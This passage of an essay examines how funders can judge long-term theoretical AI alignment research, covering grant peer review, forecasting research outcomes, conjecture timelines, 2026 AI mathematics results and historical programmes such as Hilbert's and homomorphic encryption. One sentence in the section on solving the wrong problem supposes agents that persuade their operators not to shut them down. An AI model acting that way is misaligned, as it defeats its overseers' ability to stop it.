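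*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better and found that the scores did little to separate productive grants from unproductive ones. *Research Funding*, an article on the same reanalysis, calls the scores' predictive ability barely better than chance and the differences in typical output trivial.

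These results are compatible. Reviewers may be able to tell a very good application from a mediocre one but not to rank the very good ones, which they have to do when money is short. *Research Funding* therefore argues for a modified lottery, in which reviewers pick out the applications worth funding and the grants are awarded among them at random. Both analyses also cover only grants that the NIH funded. Nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have published with the same money, so the data can't show how well reviewers reject bad proposals.

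Reviewers of the same proposal often disagree. In a 2018 study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues that imitated the NIH review process, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than their ratings of different applications. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports agreement of between 0.18 and 0.37 for nine programmes of the US National Science Foundation, and between 0.38 and 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund, on a scale where 0 is the result Pier and colleagues found and 1 is perfect agreement.

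Reviewers agree more easily on which proposals are bad than on which are good. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* used a hypothetical funding threshold and found that pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Some of this gap arises because a much wider range of scores counted as unfundable. Reviewers with more expertise did not agree with each other any more often, so hiring more distinguished reviewers may not improve agreement.

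Researchers have had little success explaining the disagreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and tested factors such as the reviewers' experience, their expertise and the research area. Several had a statistically detectable association with agreement, but most effects were small.

Reviewers sometimes agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers for a large European Union fellowship scheme, perhaps partly because most of the proposals were good and got high scores. But reviewers who agree can still be wrong, for example if everyone on a panel judges the Off-Switch Project using the same doubtful picture of future AI systems.

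*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* studied 227 funded biomedical applications and found that those whose reviewers disagreed received no more citations than the others. Applications with better average scores did receive more, in contrast to the NIH reanalysis. Some funders hope that disagreement is a useful sign, because a risky but brilliant proposal might attract both very high and very low scores. The sample is small and excludes proposals that scored too poorly to be funded. Still, funders can't assume that an alignment agenda is promising because its reviewers disagree.

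Reviewers may also be unfair to unusual ideas. In an experiment published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 researchers score 15 medical research proposals at a leading university. Highly novel proposals got lower scores, and reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own field. The experiment did not track how the proposals turned out, and most new ideas fail, so some of the penalty may have been deserved. But Kitcher's argument for dividing researchers among rivals depends on somebody funding the less popular approaches, and a penalty for novelty would make that harder even when each reviewer is reasonable.

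A theory-first agenda is novel, and the only people who can check its mathematics may work on something similar. A funder that collects reviews of theoretical papers, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI's, should therefore not treat a low average score as a measure of the agenda's chance of success.

### Rating AI research ideas before anyone tries them

Grants last for years, and nobody can give the same proposal to a hundred teams, but AI researchers have begun to run faster tests. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that other people had already reviewed. Nineteen of the ideas came from human experts and 24 from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. All the ideas were about prompting language models and were small enough to carry out within three months.

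Researchers picked a topic, received an idea at random and spent about 100 hours carrying it out. They could change the details of the experiments but not the central method. New reviewers, who did not know whether a person or a machine had produced the idea, then read the resulting paper and code. The table gives the average scores out of ten.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
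|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ones as proposals but slightly lower once the ideas had been tried, although that final difference could be chance. Much better models now exist, so the result is more useful as evidence about how well reviewers judge proposals than about the ideas AI can produce today. Among the human ideas, the correlation between the overall scores before and after the work was 0.16. Among the AI ideas it was −0.09, and for excitement it was −0.32, so the proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less exciting. These figures are imprecise. With only 19 human ideas, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily produce a measured 0.16.

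The reviewers' comments suggest why the early scores were poor guides. People who read only the proposal often assumed that the method would work. One called the result hard to predict, but said the paper would be good enough for any conference if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished work could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. One reviewer was excited by an AI proposal's plan to recruit native speakers of several languages as judges. The researcher who carried it out replaced them with a language model to save money, and a later reviewer complained. Six of the AI ideas lost human judges in this way, but excluding those six ideas hardly changes the results.

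Reviewers tend to praise theory proposals in the same way. A reviewer who writes that the Off-Switch theorem would be a breakthrough is describing the value of success, but if the form has only an overall score, this praise will count as confidence that the team can prove the theorem. Funders can ask reviewers to judge the two separately.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, avoided conditional praise by asking a question with a definite answer, namely which of two ideas for the same problem does better on a set of standard tests. They took the pairs and the results from published papers and recruited 25 experts in language processing. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs. The majority picked the winner in 22 of them (48.9%), about what guessing would achieve.

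The experts may be more accurate than this. They spent about nine minutes on each pair, and with a true accuracy of 60% they would still score this low on 45 pairs about one time in twelve. But even when the researchers picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers, accuracy was just 60%. Wen and colleagues also report that individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time. This is weak evidence of a shared understanding, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time.

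Wen and colleagues selected pairs in which the idea with more complicated mathematics was the worse one, and the experts often chose it anyway. A reviewer who prefers mathematics for good reasons would also have done badly on these pairs, so the result doesn't prove that mathematics impresses people too much in general. But it does show that a formal proposal can mislead specialists. That should worry anyone who reviews mathematical work, including theory-first agendas, which usually contain a lot of formalism.

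The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It did better, picking the winner in 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%) and in 77% of a larger set of 1,585. It was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects from the study by Si and colleagues, which it could not have seen. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing without this training, even with the same search tool.

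A follow-up from May 2026, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, reports that small models with similar training can match or beat much larger general-purpose models. Its data come from public leaderboards in natural language processing, and it has too few experiments to show how much the forecasts would help someone choose which ideas to try.

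These systems learn from thousands of comparisons with known results. Nobody could train one in the same way on theory-first agendas, because there have been only a few and most have no final result. A model might learn to predict which small conjectures mathematicians will prove, but if an AI system can attempt a lemma in an afternoon, trying to prove it takes less work than forecasting whether it will be proved.

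### Judging work that takes ten years

None of these experiments followed a decade-long attempt to build a theory. They concern marbles, coursework, three-month projects, and grants whose output researchers could count in papers and citations. The error in the marble bets probably carries over best, because the chance of seven successes in a row is the same whether the successes are marbles drawn or lemmas proved. The students' optimism probably carries over too, since mathematicians also plan by imagining the work going well. The theses took about 1.6 times as long as expected, but the size of that error does not carry over, so it doesn't justify extending a ten-year plan to sixteen years.

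The findings about reviewers are harder to apply. A scientist who can't predict citations may still spot a false assumption in a proof. But judging short AI projects is difficult even for people who can compare their opinions with hundreds of new results every year. People who judge alignment theory have much less chance to improve, because they may wait ten years to learn whether they were right about one agenda.

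In the study by Si and colleagues, about 100 hours of work exposed weaknesses that reviewers of the proposals had missed. This strengthens the case for funding a small piece of the work before judging the rest. Three months of work on the simplest case of the Off-Switch theorem could similarly reveal that the definition of shutdown is too vague to use, though it would reveal less about whether companies will ever adopt the result.

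Funders could also test their own reviewers. Before each grant starts, a reviewer could predict whether the team will reach its first-year checkpoint. If about half the teams succeed, it takes roughly 70 predictions to have a good chance of telling a reviewer who is right 65% of the time from one who is guessing. A single agenda can't supply that many, but the 60 projects UK AISI chose in its first round nearly could, if each had a checkpoint. A reviewer who predicted well would have shown some skill at judging the next year's mathematics, but not at judging whether the finished theory will apply to real AI systems.

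## How long theoretical problems take

To judge whether the Off-Switch team can prove its theorem in ten years, a reviewer could start with how long earlier conjectures (statements proposed as true but not yet proved) took to resolve. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have resolved since 1960, and the waits vary widely. The Adams conjecture took 8 years, the Weil conjectures 24, the Burnside conjecture 60 and the Heawood conjecture 78.

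### Records of famous conjectures

In 2014 AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gathered conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians had posed and resolved them. It updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the share still unresolved halves about every 117 years.

Averaging the waits of the solved conjectures would underestimate how long conjectures take, because it leaves out the ones that are still open. AI Impacts instead used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose mathematicians solved one conjecture after 10 years and another after 50, and three others are still open after 20, 60 and 60 years. All five reached the age of 10, and four stayed open past it. The 20-year-old one then drops out of the count, because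 nobody knows whether it will still be open at 50. Three reached the age of 50, and two stayed open past it. The estimated share still open after 50 years is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%, although the two solved ones took only 30 years on average.

If conjectures have a half-life of 117 years, a new one has about a 6% chance of being resolved within ten years. A conjecture that has already been open for two centuries has the same chance of being resolved in the next ten, because the curve that fits the data is exponential.

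Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also used Wikipedia's list. They found dates for 144 conjectures, 60 resolved and 84 open. In their simplest model, an open conjecture has a constant 1% chance of being resolved each year, which gives it about a 10% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within about 69. Other curves fitted about as well. Hisano and Sornette concluded that they had too little data, and that mathematics had changed too much, for a meaningful answer. For example, the number of new conjectures had tripled about every 55 years, roughly in line with the world's population.

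Both datasets contain only conjectures that people remember. A conjecture proved within two years rarely becomes famous enough to list, so the typical wait is probably shorter than in the records. Bergal points out that people may also forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would bias the records in the other direction. The Off-Switch theorem is not famous, and may have more in common with the problems missing from the lists. The records also count a disproof as a resolution, so the chance of a proof is lower than these figures.

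Forecasts based on such records are fragile. In 2010 *New Scientist* published an estimate, based on 18 solved problems, that mathematicians had about a 50% chance of settling P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP is, roughly, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In 2012 Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41%. A constant rate of 1% a year gives 41% for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem, to 2024, but only 11% for the twelve years after 2012. Hisano and Sornette also meant to allow for the growing number of mathematicians, but they may have counted years that had already passed without a proof. The problem was still unsolved at the end of 2024.

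### Problems of unknown difficulty

Some conjectures stay open for decades because hardly anyone works on them, so effort can be a more useful measure than years. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to use effort as the measure for problems whose difficulty nobody can guess to within a factor of ten. He assumes each problem has a fixed difficulty, and people solve it when their total effort reaches that amount.

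Someone this unsure has little reason to think that a problem needs 100 to 200 person-years of work rather than 1,000 to 2,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore treats every doubling of effort as equally likely to bring the solution. If x is the smallest effort that could plausibly be enough and y is the largest, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

This is the number of doublings from x to z, divided by the number from x to y. If people have already spent z and failed, they can rule out every difficulty below z. Their chance of succeeding if they raise the total to a larger amount w is then log(w/z) / log(y/z).

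Suppose proving the Off-Switch theorem takes between 5 and 20,480 person-years, a range of 12 doublings, and the proof is equally likely to come in each doubling. Other researchers have already spent 40 person-years on it and failed, which rules out the first 3 doublings and leaves 9. The five mathematicians would add 50 person-years over their ten years, raising the total to 90. That increase is 1.17 doublings, so their chance is 1.17/9, or 13%. If the earlier researchers had spent 400 person-years, the same work would cover only 0.17 of the remaining 5.7 doublings, and the chance would be 3%.

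The upper limit is a guess, but even a large error in it has a limited effect. Raising the limit to 512 times as much work adds nine doublings to the nine that remain, which only halves the 13%.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes a solution exists. Suppose there was a 40% chance at the outset that the theorem is false. The 40 person-years of failure raise that chance to 47%. The team's chance of finding a proof then falls from 13% to 7%.

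Cotton-Barratt warns that progress on parts of a problem may mean little, because one part can contain nearly all the difficulty. A team that has proved six of its seven lemmas may still have most of the work left. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models a researcher who can't tell whether a failed attempt means that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. The best strategy in this model alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones, so a funder shouldn't abandon a problem just because the first approach failed.

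### What AI solved in 2026

All these records describe human work. In 2026 AI systems began to solve major open problems much faster than people had. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by one of its models, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

A much bigger result followed on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether they can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents proved that the equations can blow up. OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the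 agents finished about 88 hours after the first one started. The company put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents had recent human work to build on, and mathematicians are arguing about who deserves the credit, as Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports.

In Cotton-Barratt's model, a run like this can double the total work on a problem several times in a week. If all 10,000 agents worked for all 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, or nearly 500 person-years. Nobody knows how an agent's hour compares with a mathematician's. But if they were equal, the same run would raise the total work on the Off-Switch problem from 40 person-years to about 530 and have a 41% chance of proving the theorem, compared with 13% for the team's ten years.

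The famous AI successes are a selected sample too, so replacing a half-life of a century with one of four days would be a mistake. OpenAI had also set its agents on other prize problems. More than half of their output went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, the only prize problem OpenAI announced it had solved that day.

### An assumption that proved false

Another result from 2026 shows the risk of building a theory on an unproved assumption. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had barely improved on these methods, so computer scientists adopted the hypotheses that no method could lower the exponents 2 and 3. They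 then argued that many other problems are hard by proving that a much faster method for any of them would also give a faster method for 3SUM or shortest paths.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both hypotheses with methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. The central algorithm came from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. An Anthropic employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related assumption, but it developed the algorithm instead, without human input. It produced about one eight-thousandth as much text as the Navier–Stokes agents. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches and failed.

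The proofs that linked these problems are still valid, so one faster method now yields faster methods for many other problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams therefore call the result a great success for their field. But some problems, such as deciding whether three of n points lie on a line, were only known to be at least as hard as 3SUM. Nobody has a faster method for these, and the old argument that none exists no longer holds. Several other hypotheses in the field are unaffected.

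The immediate practical effect is tiny. With a million numbers, going from n² to n^1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, and the new algorithm's enormous fixed overhead would outweigh that saving. A discovery like this could still seriously undermine a safety proof. If the Off-Switch proof assumed that no agent can forge the operators' signature in fewer than n² steps, a method with a slightly lower exponent would make the assumption false and leave the theorem unproved, even if forgery remained impractical. A funder should ask the team which of its assumptions are unproved and what would be left if each one failed.

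The theorem may also be false. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. An early counterexample would disappoint the Off-Switch team, but it could save the funder ten years of salaries.

### Solving the wrong problem

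AI has made it much more likely that someone can solve a precisely stated problem in time, but the problem may be the wrong one. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem lets an outside force act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof depends on a contrived one. The journalist Joseph Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts wanted to know what happens without any outside force. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't answer that question.

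The gap soon closed. On 20 November the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had proved blowup without an outside force, again with a great deal of help from AI.

Alignment theorists can't count on such a quick repair. Experts on fluids saw the gap because they already agreed on what they wanted to know. If the Off-Switch team's definition of accepting shutdown doesn't mention persuasion, an AI system could return a valid proof about agents that talk their operators out of pressing the button, and someone would have to notice the omission. Lean can check the proof, but not whether the definition captures what people meant. AI may help find better definitions, and ARC hopes to automate much of its own research, but an AI system can't prove a hope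 until someone has turned it into a precise conjecture.

Solving the right mathematical problem may still make little difference to real systems. Tao (2026) wrote on 3 September that settling the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change weather forecasting, because people already know from experience how well fluid simulations work. Nobody has similar experience with AI systems far more capable than people, so an alignment theory would have to be useful without it. A mismatch between the agents the theory describes and real AI systems would therefore matter much more.

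Even a correct solution may bring little understanding. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas about what counts as understanding change over time. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

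For a safety guarantee, understanding what the theorem states matters most, because a proof that nobody can follow still establishes its conclusion. But engineers will want to apply the Off-Switch theorem to systems that break one of its assumptions, and they will need to understand the proof to know whether the argument still holds. Mathematicians have a similar difficulty with the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove it in November. Tao describes the proof as enormous and written only in Lean, and mathematicians are still trying to extract its strategy.

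### An uncertain deadline

Faster mathematics won't help if dangerous AI arrives before the theory does, and even specialists have misjudged AI progress over a few months. On 11 June 2026, Howlett (2026), in *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations*, reported new results that cast doubt on AI's promise for fluid equations and suggested "a more human path forward". OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three months later, on 5 September. Tao came closer on 3 September, when the agents were already running, by calling a mostly AI-generated solution increasingly realistic.

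These examples are too few to show that forecasters always underestimate AI. It is also too early to judge the 2023 forecast by MIRI researchers, whose median estimate was nine years until human-level general AI. A funder therefore has to plan for several possible deadlines and may have to change course, as ARIA did.

Suppose that with slow AI progress the Off-Switch mathematicians have ten years and little help from AI. Their chance of a proof is 13%, as in the earlier example. With fast progress they have only two years, but AI agents add nearly 500 person-years of work, and the chance is 41% if the team already has the right theorem to prove. If the mathematicians need three years to define what accepting shutdown means, their chance with fast progress is close to zero. Whether faster AI progress helps a team can therefore depend on whether it already has a precise problem.

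In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that the value of extra work depends on what would happen without it. If a company's AI agents would prove the theorem in 2029 anyway, paying five mathematicians to prove it by 2028 gains one year. Paying them to find the right statement could gain more, if nobody else is trying. A funder could make the first checkpoint a version of the theorem written in Lean, with a list of the ways real AI systems break its assumptions. It could then pay for a week of AI attempts at a proof before deciding whether to fund the other nine years.

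## Four older research programmes

Records of conjectures show how long a proof can take, but for a theory-first agenda to succeed, the proof must also apply to something and people must use it. Four older research programmes show what can happen with such requirements. In the 1920s a group of mathematicians tried to prove that mathematics contains no contradictions. From 1978 cryptographers looked for a way to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Since the mid-1990s physicists have worked on building reliable quantum computers from unreliable parts. In 1982 the Japanese government set out to build computers that reason by logic.

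### Hilbert's programme

At the start of the twentieth century, mathematicians discovered contradictions in set theory, and some began to wonder whether even arithmetic was free of them. David Hilbert, a mathematician at Göttingen, wanted to restore their confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, he proposed in 1921 to rewrite mathematics as strings of symbols that follow from axioms by fixed rules, and then to prove that the rules can never produce both a statement and its negation. The proof could use only "finitary" reasoning, which deals with concrete strings of symbols and never treats an infinite collection as complete. Hilbert's group also worked on the decision problem, which was to find a mechanical procedure for determining whether any given formula of logic is provable.

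For Hilbert's programme to work, someone had to formalise mathematics, and a finitary proof of the formal system's consistency had to exist. The proof also had to be worth having. Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl doubted that it would be, and asked why the consistency of a game with symbols should make anyone believe the mathematics behind it.

Informed people disagreed about the programme's chances. In 1928 Hilbert told an international congress that his colleagues had proved number theory consistent, and that they needed only one more elementary theorem to do the same for analysis, the theory of the real numbers. Others doubted that the decision problem could be solved, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*. Weyl wrote in 1927 that nobody would ever find a decision procedure, and the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy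 agreed a year later, though neither had a proof. Both were glad, because such a procedure would have made mathematics trivial. John von Neumann, who worked on the programme, also thought there was no such procedure, and admitted that nobody knew how to prove it.

The first condition held up well, since Hilbert's group developed formal systems strong enough for the job, but the second failed. In September 1930 Kurt Gödel announced the first of two theorems that blocked the programme's central aim, and he published both in 1931. He assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, which turned statements about proofs into statements about whole numbers. The claim that a system is consistent then becomes an arithmetical formula, meaning that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove this formula about itself.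 Mathematicians believed they could translate any finitary argument into a proof inside the system, so a finitary proof of consistency would have given them the proof that Gödel had ruled out.

Hilbert had never defined precisely which methods were finitary, and Gödel at first allowed that some might lie outside the system. By about 1934 almost everyone had given up on that possibility, although a few philosophers still defend versions of it. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic, but he needed a principle that cannot be proved within arithmetic. In the same year Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that the decision problem has no solution. Gödel's first theorem had already implied this, but nobody noticed until the 1960s.

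Some of the early evidence was misleading. Throughout the 1920s Hilbert's group found decision procedures for increasingly large parts of logic, such as formulas with at most two variables. This would probably have counted as progressive by Lakatos's test. Hilbert and his co-author Wilhelm Ackermann wrote of moving closer to a solution, but they were solving special cases of a problem that had no general solution.

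The attempts to prove consistency were more informative. Ackermann's 1924 proof for a version of analysis contained an error. Von Neumann's corrected proof survived, but it left out one of the most important parts of arithmetic, the axiom of induction, which lets mathematicians prove something about all whole numbers at once. Ackermann then devised a new method, which he and Hilbert's assistant Paul Bernays believed covered arithmetic, until von Neumann found a counterexample in 1931. This pattern was a reason to discount Hilbert's announcement that the work was nearly finished. Such a pattern doesn't show that a problem is impossible, because a hard but solvable problem can look the same for years.

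### Computing on encrypted data

Suppose a hospital wants a company to analyse its patients' records without being able to read them. With ordinary encryption, the company would have to decrypt the records before it could analyse them. In 1978, Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos asked in *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms* whether another kind of encryption would allow computation on the encrypted data itself, and they thought such encryption probably existed. Cryptographers now call it fully homomorphic encryption.

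RSA, the cipher that Rivest and Adleman had just invented with Adi Shamir, already allowed multiplication of encrypted numbers. In a toy version, the hospital encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31, because 64 leaves a remainder of 31. The company multiplies 8 by 31 and gets 248, which leaves 17. This is the encryption of 8, because 8³ is 512, which also leaves 17. The company has therefore multiplied 2 by 4 without seeing either number. But it can't add them this way, and a scheme that allowed both addition and multiplication could carry out any computation.

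The programme needed a scheme that could both add and multiply encrypted data, a good reason to think the scheme was secure, and enough speed to make it useful. For three decades it did not get past the first requirement. Cryptographers found more schemes that could add and others that could multiply, and they broke many of the candidates that were meant to do both.

In 2009 Craig Gentry, a doctoral student at Stanford, published the first construction to survive. In 2010 he and three colleagues published a simpler scheme that uses ordinary whole numbers. In a toy version, the hospital's secret key is 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, the hospital adds a random even number and a random multiple of 101. One 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and another 1 + 4 + 505 = 510. To decrypt, the hospital divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even.

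The company multiplies 714 by 510 and gets 364,140. The hospital divides this by its key, 101, and gets a remainder of 35, which is odd, so it correctly reads 1 × 1 as 1. But the remainders have grown from 7 and 5 to 35. If the company multiplies by 510 again, the remainder should be 175, which is too big for a key of 101. The hospital gets 74 instead, which is even, and wrongly reads the answer as 0. Every multiplication adds this kind of noise, so the scheme can handle only a short calculation.

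Gentry solved this by refreshing the data partway through. The hospital gives the company an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the company runs the decryption procedure on the encrypted data with that encrypted key. This produces a new encryption of the same bit, whose noise comes only from the refreshing. Gentry had therefore reduced a vague search for unlimited computation to the precise and much smaller problem of finding a scheme that can run its own decryption procedure, plus one more operation, before the noise becomes too great. With such a scheme, the company can keep refreshing the data and computing for as long as it likes.

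LIMSWiki's *Homomorphic encryption* explains that the security of Gentry's scheme relies on two mathematical problems being hard, which nobody has proved. The first implementation took about 30 minutes for each basic operation on bits. In 2016 Ilaria Chillotti and colleagues cut this to under 0.1 seconds with a newer scheme, making it at least 18,000 times faster. An ordinary processor does the same operation on unencrypted bits in less than a billionth of a second, so even the newer scheme was about a hundred million times slower.

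A funder reviewing this work in 2000 would have had almost no evidence to judge it by. The question was precise, but nobody could measure how close they were to an answer, and Gentry's eventual solution did not come from combining the schemes that could add with those that could multiply. Rivest and colleagues were right that a solution probably existed, but nobody could have inferred from their judgement that finding it would take 31 years. Gentry's refreshing method would have been useful evidence, but it arrived together with the solution. After that, cryptographers could track progress by timing a single operation.

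### Quantum error correction

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are easily disturbed. *Making quantum error correction work* (Newman and Satzinger, Google, 2024) reports that even the best devices typically fail at least once in every thousand operations, while most useful applications need billions or trillions of operations. Physicists therefore want to combine many physical qubits into one far more reliable logical qubit.

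An ordinary computer could do this by storing three copies of each bit and taking a majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, the vote has about a 0.03% chance of being wrong. But nobody can copy an unknown qubit, and measuring one destroys information. In 1995 Peter Shor found a code that avoids both problems by spreading one qubit's information over nine qubits and checking whether they are consistent without reading the information itself.

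The checks also make errors, so extra qubits can do more harm than good. Over the next few years, several groups of theorists proved that there is a threshold for the physical error rate. Below it, adding enough qubits makes the logical qubit as reliable as anyone wants, but above it, adding qubits makes the logical qubit less reliable. As a rule of thumb, each step up in the size of the code multiplies the logical error rate by the ratio of the physical error rate to the threshold. For example, if the physical error rate is half the threshold, each step halves the logical error rate.

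The programme then needed hardware with error rates below the threshold, errors that behave roughly as the theory assumes, and enough qubits to be useful. Some experts thought this was unrealistic. In 1996 the physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond called the large-scale quantum computer an experimenter's nightmare. Early estimates of the threshold ranged from about one error in a million operations to one in ten thousand, and the hardware of the time made errors far more often than that.

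Experimenters then made better qubits, and theorists found codes that tolerate many more errors. One of these, the surface code, arranges qubits in a grid and has a threshold of around 1%. Even so, the American Physical Society (2024) reported that in most attempts at error correction, adding qubits still raised the error rate.

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, by Google Quantum AI and collaborators (August 2024), reported two memories that were below the threshold. Enlarging the grid from five-by-five to seven-by-seven reduced the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. The larger memory used 101 physical qubits to store one logical qubit, with an error rate of about 0.14% per round of correction.

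We can estimate from this result how much work is left. If the factor of 2.14 held for larger grids, ten more steps would bring the error rate below one in a million, with a 27-by-27 grid and about 1,450 physical qubits for each logical one. Reaching one in a trillion would take 28 steps in total and nearly 8,000 physical qubits for each logical one. Better hardware would lower these figures, and a source of error that appears only in large machines would raise them. Google's experiment also did no more than store information, while a useful computer has to calculate with many logical qubits.

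The gap between the physical error rate and the threshold was an unusually good early sign. A funder could follow it for years before any experiment benefited from error correction. But the funder could not use the threshold to work out what a full machine would cost or how many customers would want one.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up a research institute, ICOT, to develop what it called fifth-generation computers. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces the official account of the aims. ICOT was to build a prototype with about a thousand parallel processors that could perform between 100 million and a billion logical inferences, or single steps of reasoning from a rule, per second. The machine would use logic programming, in which programs are written as facts and rules. It would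 process "knowledge", whereas earlier computers processed data.

The ministry planned ten years of work on the Fifth Generation Computer Project and later added an eleventh. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reports that the project involved around 100 young engineers and a total investment of 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million.

The project needed fast parallel hardware, a logic language that suited both the hardware and programmers, and ways to represent knowledge, including common sense. Its machines also had to outperform ordinary ones, and computer companies had to want the result.

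In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), the computer scientist John McCarthy judged these conditions separately. The book he reviewed, by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, predicted substantial success for the Japanese and trouble for the United States. McCarthy had little doubt that ICOT would build its parallel machines, because he considered that straightforward engineering. He was much less hopeful about the knowledge goals, because they were vague and some needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. He had asked about work on common sense during a visit to ICOT and learned that no one there was doing any.

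In 1988 another visitor, Hermenegildo, found no complete performance tests of the PSI, ICOT's single-user machine (*Research on Parallel Logic Language Implementation and Architecture at ICOT*). He advised that a parallel system should at least run faster than sequential machines of similar cost, and pointed to the weak sales of Lisp machines, which were also designed for one language.

ICOT met its headline speed target. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993), an evaluation published ten years after Feigenbaum's optimistic book, reports a measured speed of 150 million inferences per second. The best logic-programming systems had managed only 40,000 when the project began, according to Warren's *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*. The language was a partial success. Warren admired its core but thought it too low-level for most users, partly because it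 lacked the built-in search for solutions that Prolog, the standard logic language, provides. The applications, in areas such as chip design and molecular biology, never got beyond demonstrations.

Evaluators reached very different verdicts on the project. According to the official account that Kahaner reproduces, it achieved its objectives "to a certain extent". Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called it an outstanding success, and Warren called it a considerable one. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, was less impressed, because similar applications already ran on conventional computers. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, answered critics of the project's commercial results by saying that it had never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. Several of the favourable judges had a stake in the field.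 Bibel had shared the vision since 1979, and Warren ran a rival logic-programming group that hoped to collaborate with ICOT.

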